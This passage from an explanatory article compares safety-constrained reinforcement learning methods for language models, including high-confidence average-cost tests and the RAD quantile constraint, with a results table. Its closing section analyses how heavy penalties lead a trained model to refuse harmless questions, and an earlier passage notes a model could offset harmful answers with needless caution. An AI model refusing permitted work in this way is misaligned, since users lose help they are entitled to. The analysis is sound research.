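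The opposite happened in a driving simulation. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes, with a target of obeying each of three safety rules 99% of the time. When they normalised the total, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but the model complied in only 88.7% of ordinary scenes. With separate normalisation it complied in 92.8%, still short of the target. The overall driving score rose from 0.743 to 0.774 in ordinary scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 in harder synthetic ones, but the model progressed more slowly along the route.

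Another experiment used a reward that became zero whenever the car broke any rule. The model trained with it scored 0.612 in ordinary scenes, down from 0.651 before reinforcement learning. Multiplying by zero makes every violation equally bad, so fixing one violation doesn't raise the reward while another remains. A severe penalty can therefore make a model less safe if violations are common at the start.

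### A guarantee about the average

A model's average cost can be below zero even if some of its answers are seriously harmful. If half of its answers are very safe refusals with a cost of −5 and the other half are harmful answers with a cost of +5, the average is zero. A model could in principle offset harmful answers by being needlessly cautious elsewhere.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address uncertainty about the average cost, but not this trade. They first train the model under a stricter limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the measured average cost. They then test the model on prompts not used in training and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the original limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

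They prove that the method's chance of returning a model with too high an average cost is no greater than a chosen limit, such as 5%. They report that in experiments with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method usually produced safe models and could improve on earlier methods in both harmlessness and helpfulness.

The guarantee depends on the cost model and on the size of the test. Unlike the cost model of Dai and colleagues, this one learned from comparisons alone, so a cost of zero does not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The main version of the test also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when catastrophes are rare. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 will usually miss it. Both the average and the standard deviation will then look harmless, and the model may pass.

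Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with known limits. This version would guard against wrongly approving an unsafe model, but it would rarely approve any model. If costs can range over 10,000 points, a margin of error of one point at 95% confidence would require about 150 million answers.

### Limiting the worst costs

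*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile.

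Let $Q_\theta(u)$ and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)$ be the costs at quantile $u$ for the trained model and the reference policy. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\left(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u) - Q_\theta(u)\right) du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where the weights $w$ determine which quantiles matter most and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights emphasise the average. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few percent of answers.

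This constraint is weaker than true dominance because it includes improvements but leaves out deteriorations. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model can satisfy it by lowering the cost of 99% of answers by 11 points, however much worse the remaining 1% become. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint guarantees a lower risk only if no quantile gets worse, but report that deteriorations usually shrink towards zero during training.

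RAD can make training concentrate on high-cost answers, but its update rule also reintroduces ranks. An answer earns a bonus for each tracked quantile of the model's current costs that its own cost does not exceed. Answers with costs above the highest tracked quantile therefore all get zero bonus, no matter how far above it they are.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with seven sets of weights and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The table shows averages over three runs. In the last two columns, a positive number means a lower cost than with Safe RLHF. The scale of the final column differs between rows, so only its sign and its size relative to the error are informative.

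| Weights in RAD | Safe answers | Improvement in average cost | Improvement in weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 |
| One high quantile | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 |
| Worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 |
| Rising linearly | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 |
| Rising as a power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 |
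| Wang distortion | 96% | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting model. The CVaR version was the clearest success, substantially reducing the worst costs while giving up about 9% of Safe RLHF's improvement in average cost. The equal-weight and single-quantile versions gave slightly fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF, so constraining the distribution does not automatically help.

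The cost model that guided training also scored these results. An independent test used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9% and tied on the rest. The exponential version did better, being less harmful on 28.0% and more harmful on 19.9%. These gains are modest, and they concern the worst answers in an ordinary test set, so they provide little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 answers.

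### The price of caution

The CVaR version also got a lower helpfulness score from the reward model than Safe RLHF, as did the single-quantile and linear versions. A refusal almost never breaks a safety rule, so a strong enough penalty makes refusing the best choice even for many harmless questions.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a full answer has a quality rank of 0.9 and a refusal has a rank of 0.1. The developer subtracts λ outside the rank whenever a safety classifier flags a violation, and $p$ is the probability that it flags the answer. Refusing earns more when

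$$0.9 - \lambda p < 0.1$$

The model should refuse if $p$ is above 80% with λ = 1, 8% with λ = 10, or 0.8% with λ = 100. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, λ = 100 makes refusal the better choice on every question.

Subtracting the penalty before ranking limits this damage from an unreliable classifier, because a flagged answer can lose at most its whole rank. Refusing then raises the expected reward only when $p$ exceeds about 89%. The same limit prevents a developer from punishing catastrophes more heavily.

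Adaptive penalties require choosing an acceptable violation rate instead of λ. The rate is easier to explain, but it is hard to enforce when it is very low. If the target is one violation in 10,000 answers, most batches of 1,024 contain none even when the model is exactly on target, so the program lowers λ. A batch with a single violation has a rate about ten times the target, so the program raises λ sharply. Averaging over many steps smooths these swings, but the average has to cover tens of thousands of answers, and the model keeps changing while the program collects them.
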